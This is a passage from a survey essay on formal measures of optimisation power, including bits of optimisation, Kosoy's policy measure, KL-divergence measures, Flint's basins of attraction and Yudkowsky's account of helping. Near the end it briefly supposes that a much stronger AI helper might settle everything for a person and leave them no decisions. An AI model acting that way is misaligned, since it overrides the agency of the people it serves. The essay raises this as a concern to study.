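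An optimiser can also score low while having a large effect on the world. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then encloses a star to power an endless search for evidence that the coin might have survived. It scores at most one bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway. Enclosing the star adds nothing to the score, because the AI's preference ordering depends only on the coin.

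Luck can also make the score too high. If one lottery ticket in a million wins, and the baseline is a ticket chosen at random, the winner scores 20 bits for doing what every other ticket-holder did. The expected score corrects this. Averaged over all the tickets, it is 0.00002 bits, which fairly reflects how little skill is involved.

However, we rarely know the probabilities needed to calculate an expected score, so we have to estimate them from a few attempts. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered a machine that works on a puzzle with eight equally likely states and leaves it sometimes in the best state and sometimes in the second best. In three attempts, the machine scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. But it may have been unlucky. If it reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 over the long run, its expected score is almost 3 bits.

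Adding the three scores gives 7 bits, since the attempts are independent. The commenter found it odd that solving more puzzles should make a machine more powerful. The sum makes sense as the amount of optimisation the machine has done, and the average as a measure of what it can do in one attempt. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Building it was a single piece of work for its programmers, but the computer had to optimise every game separately.

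### Effort

Armstrong also defended the measure against the complaint that exhaustive search gets the maximum score. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion he started in 2012, he argued that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware, its power supply and the time it has. Suppose somebody is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something. If its exhaustive search would take longer than a year, the AI scores zero.

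His critic answered that the same search would get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. That is true. A program that tries a thousand random designs a second and keeps the best would score, on average, about 20 bits after ten minutes and 39 after ten years. Armstrong saw no contradiction, because these are two different systems. The difference is a problem only for someone who wants a single score for the algorithm, regardless of what it runs on. The critic largely conceded the point.

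A harder objection in the same discussion involves two tasks. One is to find the number that must be added to x to make z, which is simple subtraction. The other is to find values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general. We can choose examples in which a random guess is equally likely to solve either task. A pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a machine that solves the second, though that machine would be far more remarkable.

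The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar difficulty in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Suppose a system must output a string of ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, yet a few lines of code can do it. Many more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so producing one counts as fewer bits of optimisation, but it seems to need much more intelligence.

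Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the pattern at once and invents the short program without noticing any effort. Someone who could only try strings at random, and learn whether each one passed, would find the alternating string harder to hit than a song. He thought impressiveness was a more complicated idea that has to account for how humans search. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it also means that the score is a poor measure of difficulty for any particular searcher.

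A later commenter said they had confused power with effort for years. In their account, power is the effect that others can observe, however the system produces it. Effort, or optimisation pressure, depends on the search method and how much work it does, such as the number of rounds of search multiplied by the work in each round. The distinction helps with Ord's example, where a short program has enormous power but exerts very little effort.

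### When to take the score

A score also depends on when we measure it. Suppose we rank chess positions by the pieces each side has left. A player who has just given up a queen to force checkmate five moves later will score worse than a random player. The end of the game is the natural time to judge, but many activities, such as keeping a room tidy, have no clear end.

We might then judge the whole period by its best, worst or median state. Using the best state favours a robot that tidies the room once and then lets it get messy again, while using the worst favours one that never lets it get very untidy. We can't average the states, because a preference ordering ranks them without measuring how much better one is than another. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would rule out the queen sacrifice.

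One way round this is to score only the state at a single late moment, and to count anything from the past that still matters as part of that state, such as the owner's memory of having lived in a tidy room. This avoids combining many moments into one score, but someone still has to choose the moment.

### Inferring what a system prefers

So far we have taken the preference ordering as given. With a stranger, an animal or an unfamiliar machine, we have to infer it from behaviour, and we risk choosing an ordering that puts whatever happened at the top. To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the preferences, further evidence to infer the system's power, and later events to test both.

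He connects this to minimum message length, a version of the principle that simpler explanations are better. To send someone a record of everything a system did, we can either send the record itself, or first describe what the system wants and how good it is at getting it, and then send only the details that description doesn't predict. Crediting the system with preferences is worthwhile if the second message is shorter in total.

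For example, suppose thirty coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence of heads and tails. The hypothesis that a mind wanted exactly that sequence doesn't shorten the description, because stating which of the 2³⁰ possible sequences it wanted takes 30 bits, the same as reporting the tosses directly.

Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that no equally good description leaves out preferences. The coin that always lands heads fails this condition, but Deep Blue meets it for a human observer. The observer can't predict Deep Blue's moves, and a full description of its circuits would be enormously long, but from "it plays to win, and plays very well" the observer can predict the result against new opponents and from unfamiliar positions.

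Whether the second condition holds depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human being from the workings of the brain, without needing to refer to preferences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a related definition that is also based on prediction, in which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming the function is being optimised predicts the decision well.

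#### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

Hanson worried that without a narrow enough idea of which preferences are likely, we could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something, though he added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Optimization* that inferring preferences is useful only if it makes some future outcomes more surprising than others. Most things we call optimisers have preferences that last much longer than the time between our observations, and members of the same class, such as humans, often want similar things. We can therefore use what we learn on one occasion to predict the next.

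Roko's program that alternates between states A and B is a good test. Legg suggested that it has a preference for the alternating history. That fits, but "it alternates" is at least as short and predicts just as much, so the program is like the coin in this respect. This might change if people kept disturbing the toy universe in different ways and the program found a different way to restore the pattern each time. A preference for alternation would then predict that the pattern would return, while a list of the program's usual steps would not.

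A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and choosing the goal with the highest score, but noted that this would assign every system the goal of obeying the laws of physics, which every system achieves perfectly.

Behaviour that looks circular may not come from circular preferences. If a jailer offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours, the prisoner will not choose the same thing each time. A prisoner who has just eaten has less use for more food, so the choices fit a consistent ordering once the outcomes include what the prisoner has already had. Yudkowsky makes an exception for cases where the states along the way are valuable in themselves. A useful test, from another commenter, is whether going round the cycle leaves the chooser worse off than staying put. By this test the prisoner's preferences are not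 circular, unlike those of the stamp collector, who has lost thirty cents.

Sometimes we can recognise optimisation without knowing anything about the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible cables that carry huge currents without resistance at high temperatures. The cables are an excellent way to move electricity, whatever the aliens wanted it for. An observer can also underestimate an optimiser that knows more than the observer does. The main sign is that its plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

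#### How strong is the evidence?

One commenter objected that the score is like a p-value, and not a ratio of how likely the result is with and without an optimiser. That objection matters here too, though the commenter noted that the score does work as evidence if an optimiser is equally likely to reach any number of bits.

We can check this by supposing that an optimiser is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits. A score of exactly 10 bits is then about 15 times as likely with an optimiser as without one, although chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 attempts. At 20 bits the ratio is about 15,000, although chance would do that well only about once in a million attempts. Each extra bit doubles the ratio, as Yudkowsky's interpretation requires, but the evidence for an optimiser is about 70 times weaker than one would infer from the score alone.

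### Kosoy's measure over policies

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has turned these ideas into a formal measure that she applies to policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible history of actions and observations, so it covers what the agent would do even in situations that never arise.

Kosoy begins with the most severe form of Hanson's problem. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she notes that every policy is perfect according to some utility function, namely one that rewards following exactly that policy. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on similar grounds that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees, because these contrived functions are as complicated as the behaviour they are meant to explain.

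The simplest version of her measure appears in a summary of one of her talks. For an agent G and a utility function U, it is

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)],

where π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution and U(G) is the utility that the agent's own policy achieves. This is Yudkowsky's formula with policies in place of outcomes.

To infer what the agent wants, Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the utility function. K(U), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The probability that the agent has utility function U is proportional to

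2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)],

so the best candidate has the largest value of g(G|U) − K(U). A table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, but describing that goal takes so many bits that the table gets no credit for achieving it.

The baseline also affects which goal is inferred. Suppose a 1,000,000-bit program makes two million yes-or-no choices. If the baseline treats every sequence of choices as equally likely, the probability of matching the program exactly is 2^(−2,000,000). The contrived goal "act exactly like this program" then gains two million bits but takes only about one million bits to describe, so it may score higher than the program's actual goal. Kosoy avoids this by using a simplicity prior over policies as the baseline. The program's own policy then has a probability of at least roughly 2^(−1,000,000), so the contrived goal gains at most about one million bits,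 which its description length cancels.

The fuller version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* infers the agent's beliefs along with its utility function. It also replaces the probability of a random policy doing as well with the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

The minimum is taken over every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π. M is a general-purpose computer that determines the agent's beliefs. The agent considers an environment more probable the shorter its program is on M. The supremum (sup) is the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach. If the simplest policy that does at least as well as π takes 5,000 bits to describe, and the utility function and beliefs together take 1,000, the agent scores 4,000 bits under that choice of U and M.

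Contrived utility functions again fail to produce a high value. The policy π always does as well as itself, so the first term can't exceed K(π). A function that rewards only π takes about K(π) bits to describe, so the difference is roughly zero or less. The value is high only if the goal is much simpler to describe than any policy that achieves it as well as π does.

This is the strongest answer to Hanson among the proposals here, since it explains which preferences to reject and by how much. But it still requires the earlier choices. The simpler version needs a boundary around the agent, the circle that Demski said somebody must draw, so that we can imagine a different policy inside it. It also needs a baseline, which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* makes explicit by defining an agent's intelligence relative to a "baseline policy mixture".

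Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so any practical use would rely on estimates. Kosoy hasn't shown that the inferred utility function is unique, either. She conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be equivalent in a certain sense, but later noted that the conjecture was false as stated and that other versions might be true.

A commenter on the summary of Kosoy's talk pointed out a further risk in using the method on people. An ordinary person's behaviour may promote happiness, measured as certain chemical states in the brain, about as well as it promotes the happiness people would endorse if they were much wiser. The chemical version is probably simpler to describe, so the complexity penalty would favour it.

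## Rival measures: strength of preference, disturbance and the behaviour of systems

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst or the best. The first action has an expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) of 3 and the second has 2, but Yudkowsky's formula assigns 0.58 bits to the first and 0.79 to the second.

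Doing nothing leaves all three outcomes equally likely, which gives an expected utility of 2.33 and an expected score of 0.72 bits. Ranked by expected utility, the sure thing comes first, doing nothing second and the gamble last. Ranked by bits, the order is reversed. If the middle outcome had a utility of 0.1 instead of 3, the same bit scores would put the three options in the right order.

Strength of preference can also change how impressive a result looks. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair imagines two processes that reach the same utility, each with the same baseline chance of doing better, and so the same number of bits of optimisation. The second looks less impressive than the first if it could have reached far higher utilities, because it missed more, and more impressive if it could have ended up with far lower ones, because it avoided more.

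Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Given a utility function, we can measure how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. If every gamble over the three outcomes counts equally, a quarter of them are worth at least 3 and two-thirds are worth at least 2. The sure thing, worth 3, then scores 2 bits and the gamble, worth 2, scores 0.58, which ranks them correctly. But this space of gambles gave infinite scores earlier, and it would do so again for a plan certain to produce the best outcome.

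### Six conditions

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information when he derived it from probabilities. Later in 2023 they listed six conditions a measure based on utilities should meet. Below, p is the baseline distribution, q and r are the distributions two actions would produce, and E_q[u] is the expected utility under q.

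| Condition | In symbols |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | OP(p, q, u) is continuous in p, q and u |
| 2. The unit of utility doesn't matter | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for any α > 0 |
| 3. The zero of utility doesn't matter | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for any β |
| 4. No change in expected utility scores zero | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q[u] = E_p[u] |
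| 5. Higher expected utility scores higher | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q[u] > E_r[u] |
| 6. A mixture of two actions scores the average of their scores | OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ between 0 and 1 |

Yudkowsky's measure meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 because it ignores the size of utilities and its expected score is an average by definition. It fails conditions 4 and 5, as the opening example shows. It also fails condition 1 when outcomes tie. With utilities of 0, 3.99 and 4, certainty of the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, but raising the 3.99 to 4 lowers the score to 0.58.

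MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning that we should learn something from it that we can't learn from expected utility. Their Proposition 1 makes this look unlikely, because it shows that any measure meeting all six conditions is just expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit.

The proof starts from condition 6, which makes the score of a gamble the average of the scores of its possible results. So we only need to know v(x), the score for getting outcome x for certain. By condition 5, averages of v must rank all gambles in the same order as averages of u. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two functions can do this only if they differ by no more than their zero and unit, so v = au + b for some positive a. Condition 4 then fixes b, because leaving the baseline unchanged must score zero. The result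 is

OP(p, q, u) = a × (E_q[u] − E_p[u]).

The factor a may depend on the baseline and the preferences, and it must cancel the unit of utility, so multiplying every utility by 100 divides a by 100. One possible choice is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. In the opening example, this gives 0.17 for the sure thing, 0 for doing nothing and −0.08 for the gamble.

The conditions need an exception for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Under condition 2, shrinking a person's utilities towards zero doesn't change the score. But when the utilities reach zero, all outcomes are equally good, so the score drops to zero under condition 4. This jump violates condition 1.

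The proposition is less surprising given that condition 5 already requires the measure to rank actions exactly as expected utility does. Condition 6 adds that the gaps between scores must be proportional to the gaps in expected utility. For one agent choosing between actions in one situation, the measure therefore adds nothing to expected utility. The factor a matters only when we compare different agents or situations, and the proposition doesn't rule out an illuminating way of choosing it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regarded their result as moderately strong evidence against finding one. They did not include a condition for sequences of actions, comparable to Shannon's requirement that the information from independent events add up, but they thought adding one was the most promising direction for further work.

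We could also reject some of the conditions. One commenter asked about a person who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, condition 5 gives it the higher score, although the robbery is harder to pull off. Someone replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and a bank robber who makes little money and doesn't enjoy it has done nothing useful by his own standards. Difficulty and usefulness are both reasonable things to measure, but no single number can measure both.

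### Adding utilities to the formula

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to keep the logarithm and add utilities. Instead of asking how much of the baseline probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, it asks how much of the baseline's expected utility comes from them. To make the choice of zero irrelevant, it measures every utility from the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over every y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over every y ].

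The formula was meant to give the second-best of three outcomes a higher score when it is almost as good as the best. But the second-best outcome always scores zero, because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum and the two sums are therefore equal. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, so the gamble scores 0.40, which is still more than the sure thing.

The formula also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring. The three real outcomes now lie 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the worst, so they get almost equal weight. The best scores 1.58 bits and the middle one 0.58, as they do in Yudkowsky's original formula. Adding the impossible outcome raises the scores and almost removes the effect of the utilities, which is a good reason to reject the measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*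 mistakenly concludes that a sufficiently terrible addition makes the score as low as we like, on the grounds that nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding it.

Altair's 2012 proposal was based on the rate at which expected utility changes. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, since self-improving processes get increasing returns. He therefore divided the rate of change by the absolute value of expected utility. If expected utility is 100 and rising by 5 a year, the score is 0.05 a year, and a process that maintains this score doubles its expected utility about every 14 years.

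But adding 900 to every utility, which changes no preference, cuts the score to 0.005. If expected utility passes through zero, the score becomes infinite. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero at the point where a process has no resources left and can't do anything. This confuses a process's resources with its preferences. People who give their last money to a cause they care about may prefer the result to keeping the money.

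One commenter thought the rate of change was enough, without requiring exponential growth. Another suggested dividing by a standard deviation, which has the same unit as utility but doesn't depend on where zero is set. A similar proposal in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts how many standard deviations the expected utility has risen above the baseline's average. In the opening example the standard deviation is 1.70, so the sure thing scores 0.39 and the gamble −0.20. An outcome with no chance of occurring doesn't affect the score.

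This is probably the most sensible of the measures that Proposition 1 allows, but unlike bits, its scores don't add up across independent problems. Improving the outcomes of two independent, equally important problems by one standard deviation each raises their total by only 1.41 standard deviations, because the total also has a larger spread. The scale is also very different for rare successes. If an outcome can only be good or bad, securing a good one that had a 1 in 1,024 chance scores 32 standard deviations, compared with 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. For a chance of about 1 in a million, the scores are 1,024 standard deviations and 20 bits.

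The same commenter thought we could set the baseline to 0 and the highest possible utility to 1 for strong optimisers. The sure thing then scores 0.4. But turning a coin to heads would score 1, the same as designing the best possible car. This scale therefore measures how close a result is to optimal rather than how rare it is.

### Utility as description length

A different way to connect utility with bits comes from data compression. Morse code gives the common letter "e" a single dot and the rarer "q" four symbols. Similarly, the best code for a set of outcomes uses −log₂ m(x) bits for an outcome to which a model gives probability m(x). John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, turned preferences into such a model by treating better outcomes as more probable:

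m(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y), where the sum runs over all outcomes.

The description length of x is then a constant minus u(x), so each extra unit of utility saves one bit. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the model's probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the description lengths are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The sure thing takes 1.64 bits to describe and the gamble takes 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference equals the difference in their expected utilities. An agent that minimises the expected description length of the world in this code therefore maximises expected utility, and any expected-utility maximiser over a finite set of outcomes has such a code.

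The equivalence is exact, so rescaling the utilities also rescales the number of bits, which therefore can't measure optimisation. If we write the same preferences as 0, 30 and 40, the difference between the two actions becomes ten bits. Wentworth himself noted that every positive multiple of the utilities gives another valid model.

A commenter tested the idea with a world of 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which someone dislikes a quarter and likes the rest equally. Naming a state takes 100 bits, and naming one that the person likes takes 99.58, so satisfying the person seems to be worth only 0.42 bits. Wentworth defended this figure, arguing that such a large target is easy to hit. He added that compression gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is, which utilities alone do not.

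However, the 0.42 bits come from comparing two codes, one for all the states and one for only the liked states. This is Yudkowsky's measure again, with every state equally likely. Wentworth's definition uses the same code before and after optimisation. If liked states have a utility of 1 and disliked ones 0, moving from a random state to a liked one saves an average of 0.25 bits. If liked states have a utility of 10 instead, the move saves an average of 2.5 bits.

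The description length does have a useful interpretation. It is the sum of two parts:

average length = entropy of q + KL(q‖m).

The entropy is lower when the outcome is more predictable, and the KL divergence is lower when the outcomes look more like the model. In general an optimiser doesn't try to match the model, because other outcomes can have a shorter description. In the three-outcome example, matching the model exactly takes 1.12 bits on average, while always getting the best outcome takes 0.64. But if the entropy cannot change, as in some physical systems, only the KL divergence can vary, and maximising utility means making the world look like the model. Wentworth shows how to put other problems in this form. For example, if an agent chooses whether a coin toss or a die roll decides some result, we can imagine that both always happen and include both in the description. The entropy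 is then the same whichever the agent chooses.

When utility has no upper limit, as for someone who wants as many paperclips as possible, the sum in the formula is infinite and so is every description length. Wentworth handles this by setting a limit on the number of paperclips and then raising it. All the lengths grow without bound, but the description of a world with one more paperclip is always one bit shorter. Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already had the same idea, and MacDermott confirmed in the comments that one part of Friston's theory of action has the same formula.

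### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed giving up condition 6. His measure needs a way to say how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of whether anyone likes the result. The amount of optimisation is then the least disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. With the KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

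OP(p, q, u) = min KL(p‖p′), taken over every p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u].

An action gets no credit for disturbance beyond the minimum needed to match its expected utility. In the opening example, the action that guarantees the middle outcome rules out two outcomes that the baseline allowed, so its own disturbance is infinite by this measure. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes also give an expected utility of 3, and no distribution closer to the baseline gives as much. Reaching those probabilities takes 0.14 bits of disturbance, so the action scores 0.14 bits.

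For an action that lowers expected utility, the score is minus the least disturbance needed to get from q to a distribution as good as the baseline. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, because moving from an even chance to a 7/12 chance of the best outcome would restore the baseline expected utility. The measure therefore ranks the three options correctly and gives doing nothing a score of exactly zero. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that it meets the first five conditions.

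Garrabrant's formula puts the baseline first in the KL divergence, while the calculations for best-of-N selection put the new distribution first. This order matters a great deal. If a good outcome and a bad one are equally likely under the baseline, any distribution at least as good as q must give the good outcome at least as high a probability as q does, so the least disturbance is that of q itself.

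| Probability of the good outcome | Baseline first, KL(p‖q) | New distribution first, KL(q‖p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

If the baseline comes first, the divergence averages over what would have happened otherwise. The bad outcome has half the weight in that average, and its contribution grows without limit as its new probability shrinks to zero. If the new distribution comes first, outcomes that no longer happen drop out of the average. Only the good outcome is left, and since it has become twice as likely, the divergence is one bit.

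Making the good outcome certain, even by just turning over a coin, therefore scores infinity by Garrabrant's formula. But making the bad outcome certain scores only −1 bit, because the formula for losses starts from q. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel intended the loss formula for accidental damage. For deliberate harm, they suggested using the least disturbance needed to do at least as badly. Making the bad outcome certain would then score minus infinity.

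Reversing the KL divergence removes the infinity and brings the measure close to Yudkowsky's. Certainty of the best outcome then scores −log₂ of its baseline probability, exactly as in his measure. For any other outcome the reversed measure never exceeds his, because one way to do at least as well on average is to keep the baseline and discard everything worse than that outcome, which takes exactly his number of bits. The guarantee of the middle outcome, for example, scores 0.12 bits instead of 0.58. But the jump at ties also returns, so the score for certainty of an outcome worth 4 still drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58 when another outcome's utility rises from 3.99 to 4. Garrabrant's idea therefore solves the problem of the opening example in either direction, but it produces infinities in the original direction and jumps in the reversed one.

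### Systems that converge on a target

All these measures compare what happened with a baseline. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looked instead at how a system behaves over time. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

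His first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess, x, to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint counts every number the variable can hold as a starting point in the basin, which is too generous, although he acknowledges that every basin has an edge. From −1 the program converges on the negative root, and from 1,000, with his step size, it overshoots by more and more each time.

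A team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint is another optimising system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. By contrast, billiard balls come to rest somewhere else if we move one while they are rolling, and a satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there.

Flint's definition also handles two difficult cases from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small region, but it does not optimise, because the target is no smaller than the basin and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. The other case is whether the liver of a person trying to earn money is itself optimising for money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether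 a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

He proposes three ways to compare optimising systems:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball rolling into a valley copes with a push but not with a barrier. If a robot is there to lift it over the barrier, the combined system is more robust.
- **Duality** is how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily, but a tree growing to its full size does not.
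- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory can send the vase somewhere else, while no microscopic change will make the ball roll to another place.

With this approach, we can disturb the actual system and watch what happens, so we don't need to compare it with a world without the optimiser. The target is wherever the system keeps ending up, so nobody has to supply a utility function or preferences. The approach applies to trees and thermostats as easily as to people.

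A drawback of Flint's definition is that a configuration is either in the target or outside it. Someone trying to get rich always prefers a higher bank balance, so there is no highest balance to serve as the target. The definition also requires the target to be small without saying how to measure its size. One commenter pointed out that we could add any number of irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero. With a hundred extra switches, the basin would contain 2¹⁰⁰ times as many configurations while the target stayed the same size, so the system would look 100 bits more powerful if we compared their sizes. Flint avoids an explicit baseline, but anyone who wants to turn his definition into a number has to decide which configurations to count and how much weight to give each.

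Another commenter asked about a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one go. It doesn't make a series of improving guesses, and overwriting a number halfway through would ruin the answer, yet it seems to be optimising as much as the square-root program is. A later reviewer said that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because if a system reaches the target from anywhere in the basin, moving it to another point in the basin is the same as starting it there. Without that condition, the definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor in the mathematics of changing systems, as Flint acknowledged.

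### Moving up an ordering

By the time he wrote *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair had stopped using utilities and instead defined optimisation as movement up an ordering. He measures this movement by scoring the starting and final states with Yudkowsky's formula and subtracting the starting score from the final one.

With eight equally likely states, moving from the seventh best to the second best scores 2 − 0.19 = 1.81 bits, and moving back scores −1.81. Staying put scores zero, so a system that does nothing no longer gets credit for starting in a good state. The scores for successive moves add up, since moving from seventh to fourth gives 0.81 bits and from fourth to second gives another 1.

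The ordering ranks states by what they are, not by what they will lead to. Altair imagines a rocket that has to bring rock samples back to Earth from another planet. A state is good if the samples are safely on Earth, and all other states are equally bad. So a fully fuelled rocket on the launch pad ranks no higher than the wreckage of an exploded one. To call the fuelled rocket more promising, we would have to consider the probabilities of what comes next, and this is where Altair thinks utility functions belong.

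Altair explained why in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Suppose the states from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E, and an agent in state C has two options. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which option is better. If the utilities of A to D are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first option is worth 2.4. The second is worth 2.1 if E has a utility of 3.5, and 6 if E has a utility of 10. An agent that understands that its actions have uncertain results needs numbers like these, but natural selection doesn't, because mutations simply occur and some of the organisms that carry them die. Altair therefore saw agents as a special kind of optimiser, and he wanted to understand optimisation in general before this more complicated case.

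On this view, the example of the sure thing and the gamble is a problem for a theory of agents. A ranking can score the outcome that actually occurs, but we shouldn't expect to choose actions by averaging those scores, so the fault lies in the expected score rather than the ranking. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's original formula, but it means giving up the expected score, which was useful for separating skill from luck.

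Other readers doubted that the distinction is so sharp. One pointed out that a system can choose an action without ranking the gambles, for example by picking at random. Another imagined a ball that settles in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and wondered whether those frequencies could serve as utilities. He saw that inferring utilities from the ball's behaviour and then using them to judge that behaviour would be circular. Altair replied that he had been working with deterministic systems, so the question of frequency did not arise.

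An ordering alone also gives little information about how strongly a system optimises. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, notes that we can easily tell whether a system is moving up an ordering, but that comparing how strongly two systems do so usually requires a probability measure or a utility function as well. If one system climbs from A to C and another from C to E, the ordering doesn't determine which climb is larger. Altair can compare the two climbs in bits, but only because he reintroduces a baseline distribution.

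The broad definition covers many things. Altair agreed with a reader that a solar flare would probably qualify. Another Dovetail page, *Defining optimization*, lists simple attractors as a difficult case, because most definitions include them although people are usually interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive. The reviewer of Flint's essay thought that the definition left out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A driver who has memorised one route to one airport, and can get back to it after a wrong turn, meets Flint's definition. The reviewer would reserve the word "agent" for a driver who could arrive in an unfamiliar city and find the way.

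## Steering your own future and having it steered for you

A friend who drives a visitor to the airport and a kidnapper who drives them to a warehouse both steer the visitor's future, but only the friend is heading where the visitor wants to go. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky uses this difference to define help. By his definition, helping someone means steering their future in roughly the direction they are trying to steer it themselves.

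The alternative is to "live by your own strength", which means steering your own future. Nobody does this perfectly, and Yudkowsky asks only that people can understand some of the connection between their actions and the consequences. The phrase comes from his essay *Living By Your Own Strength*, published eleven days earlier, which contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, with people today, who rely on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepted that present civilisation depends on specialisation, but he didn't think the trend towards it had to continue for ever.

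By this definition, we can help only something that is already steering towards an outcome. Watering a tree, clearing parasites off its bark and cutting away its dead branches all help it, because a tree already tends to take in water and produce seeds, which wouldn't happen at random. This makes it an optimising system in the sense used in *The ground of optimization*. Nudging a billiard ball into a pocket may help the player, but it can't help the ball, which wasn't steering towards any particular resting place. Economic advice can help a country without helping each of its citizens, but it is hard to say what the country as a whole is steering towards. Advisers get round this by offering things that are useful for almost any aim, such as money.

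A helper may also cause problems by misjudging what someone wants. Yudkowsky was interested in the problems that remain even if the helper knows exactly what that person wants.

### Slack

Human helpers leave much for the other person to do. The friend gets the visitor to the airport, but the visitor chose the flight, packed the bag and will decide what to do after landing. Even in the areas where people help each other most, the helper probably hasn't used every connection between action and outcome that the other person can see. Yudkowsky uses "slack" for the part of your future that the helper has not determined and that you can still steer yourself.

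We have little experience of one mind helping another that is much less intelligent. The closest comparison is parents helping their children, but it is a loose one, because parents can't predict the future or control their children in fine detail, so they leave them some freedom whether they mean to or not.

A far stronger helper might leave you no decisions to make. Suppose it understands every connection between action and outcome that you do, and many more. Anything it leaves open could turn out worse than the best outcome it could have arranged, so if it cares only about the result, it has a reason to settle everything in advance, even if it bears you no ill will. It would hold back only if you also wanted to do some of the steering and it gave weight to that.

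Yudkowsky mentions a claim that animals, other things being equal, prefer rewarding themselves to being rewarded by a caretaker. He found it in a commentary in a book on the evolution of morality, but the principle cited to support it seemed to be about something else, and he couldn't tell whether the result was real. His case that people want to do the steering themselves therefore depends on what they say they want when they think about examples, so the examples have to be good.

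### Two dangers

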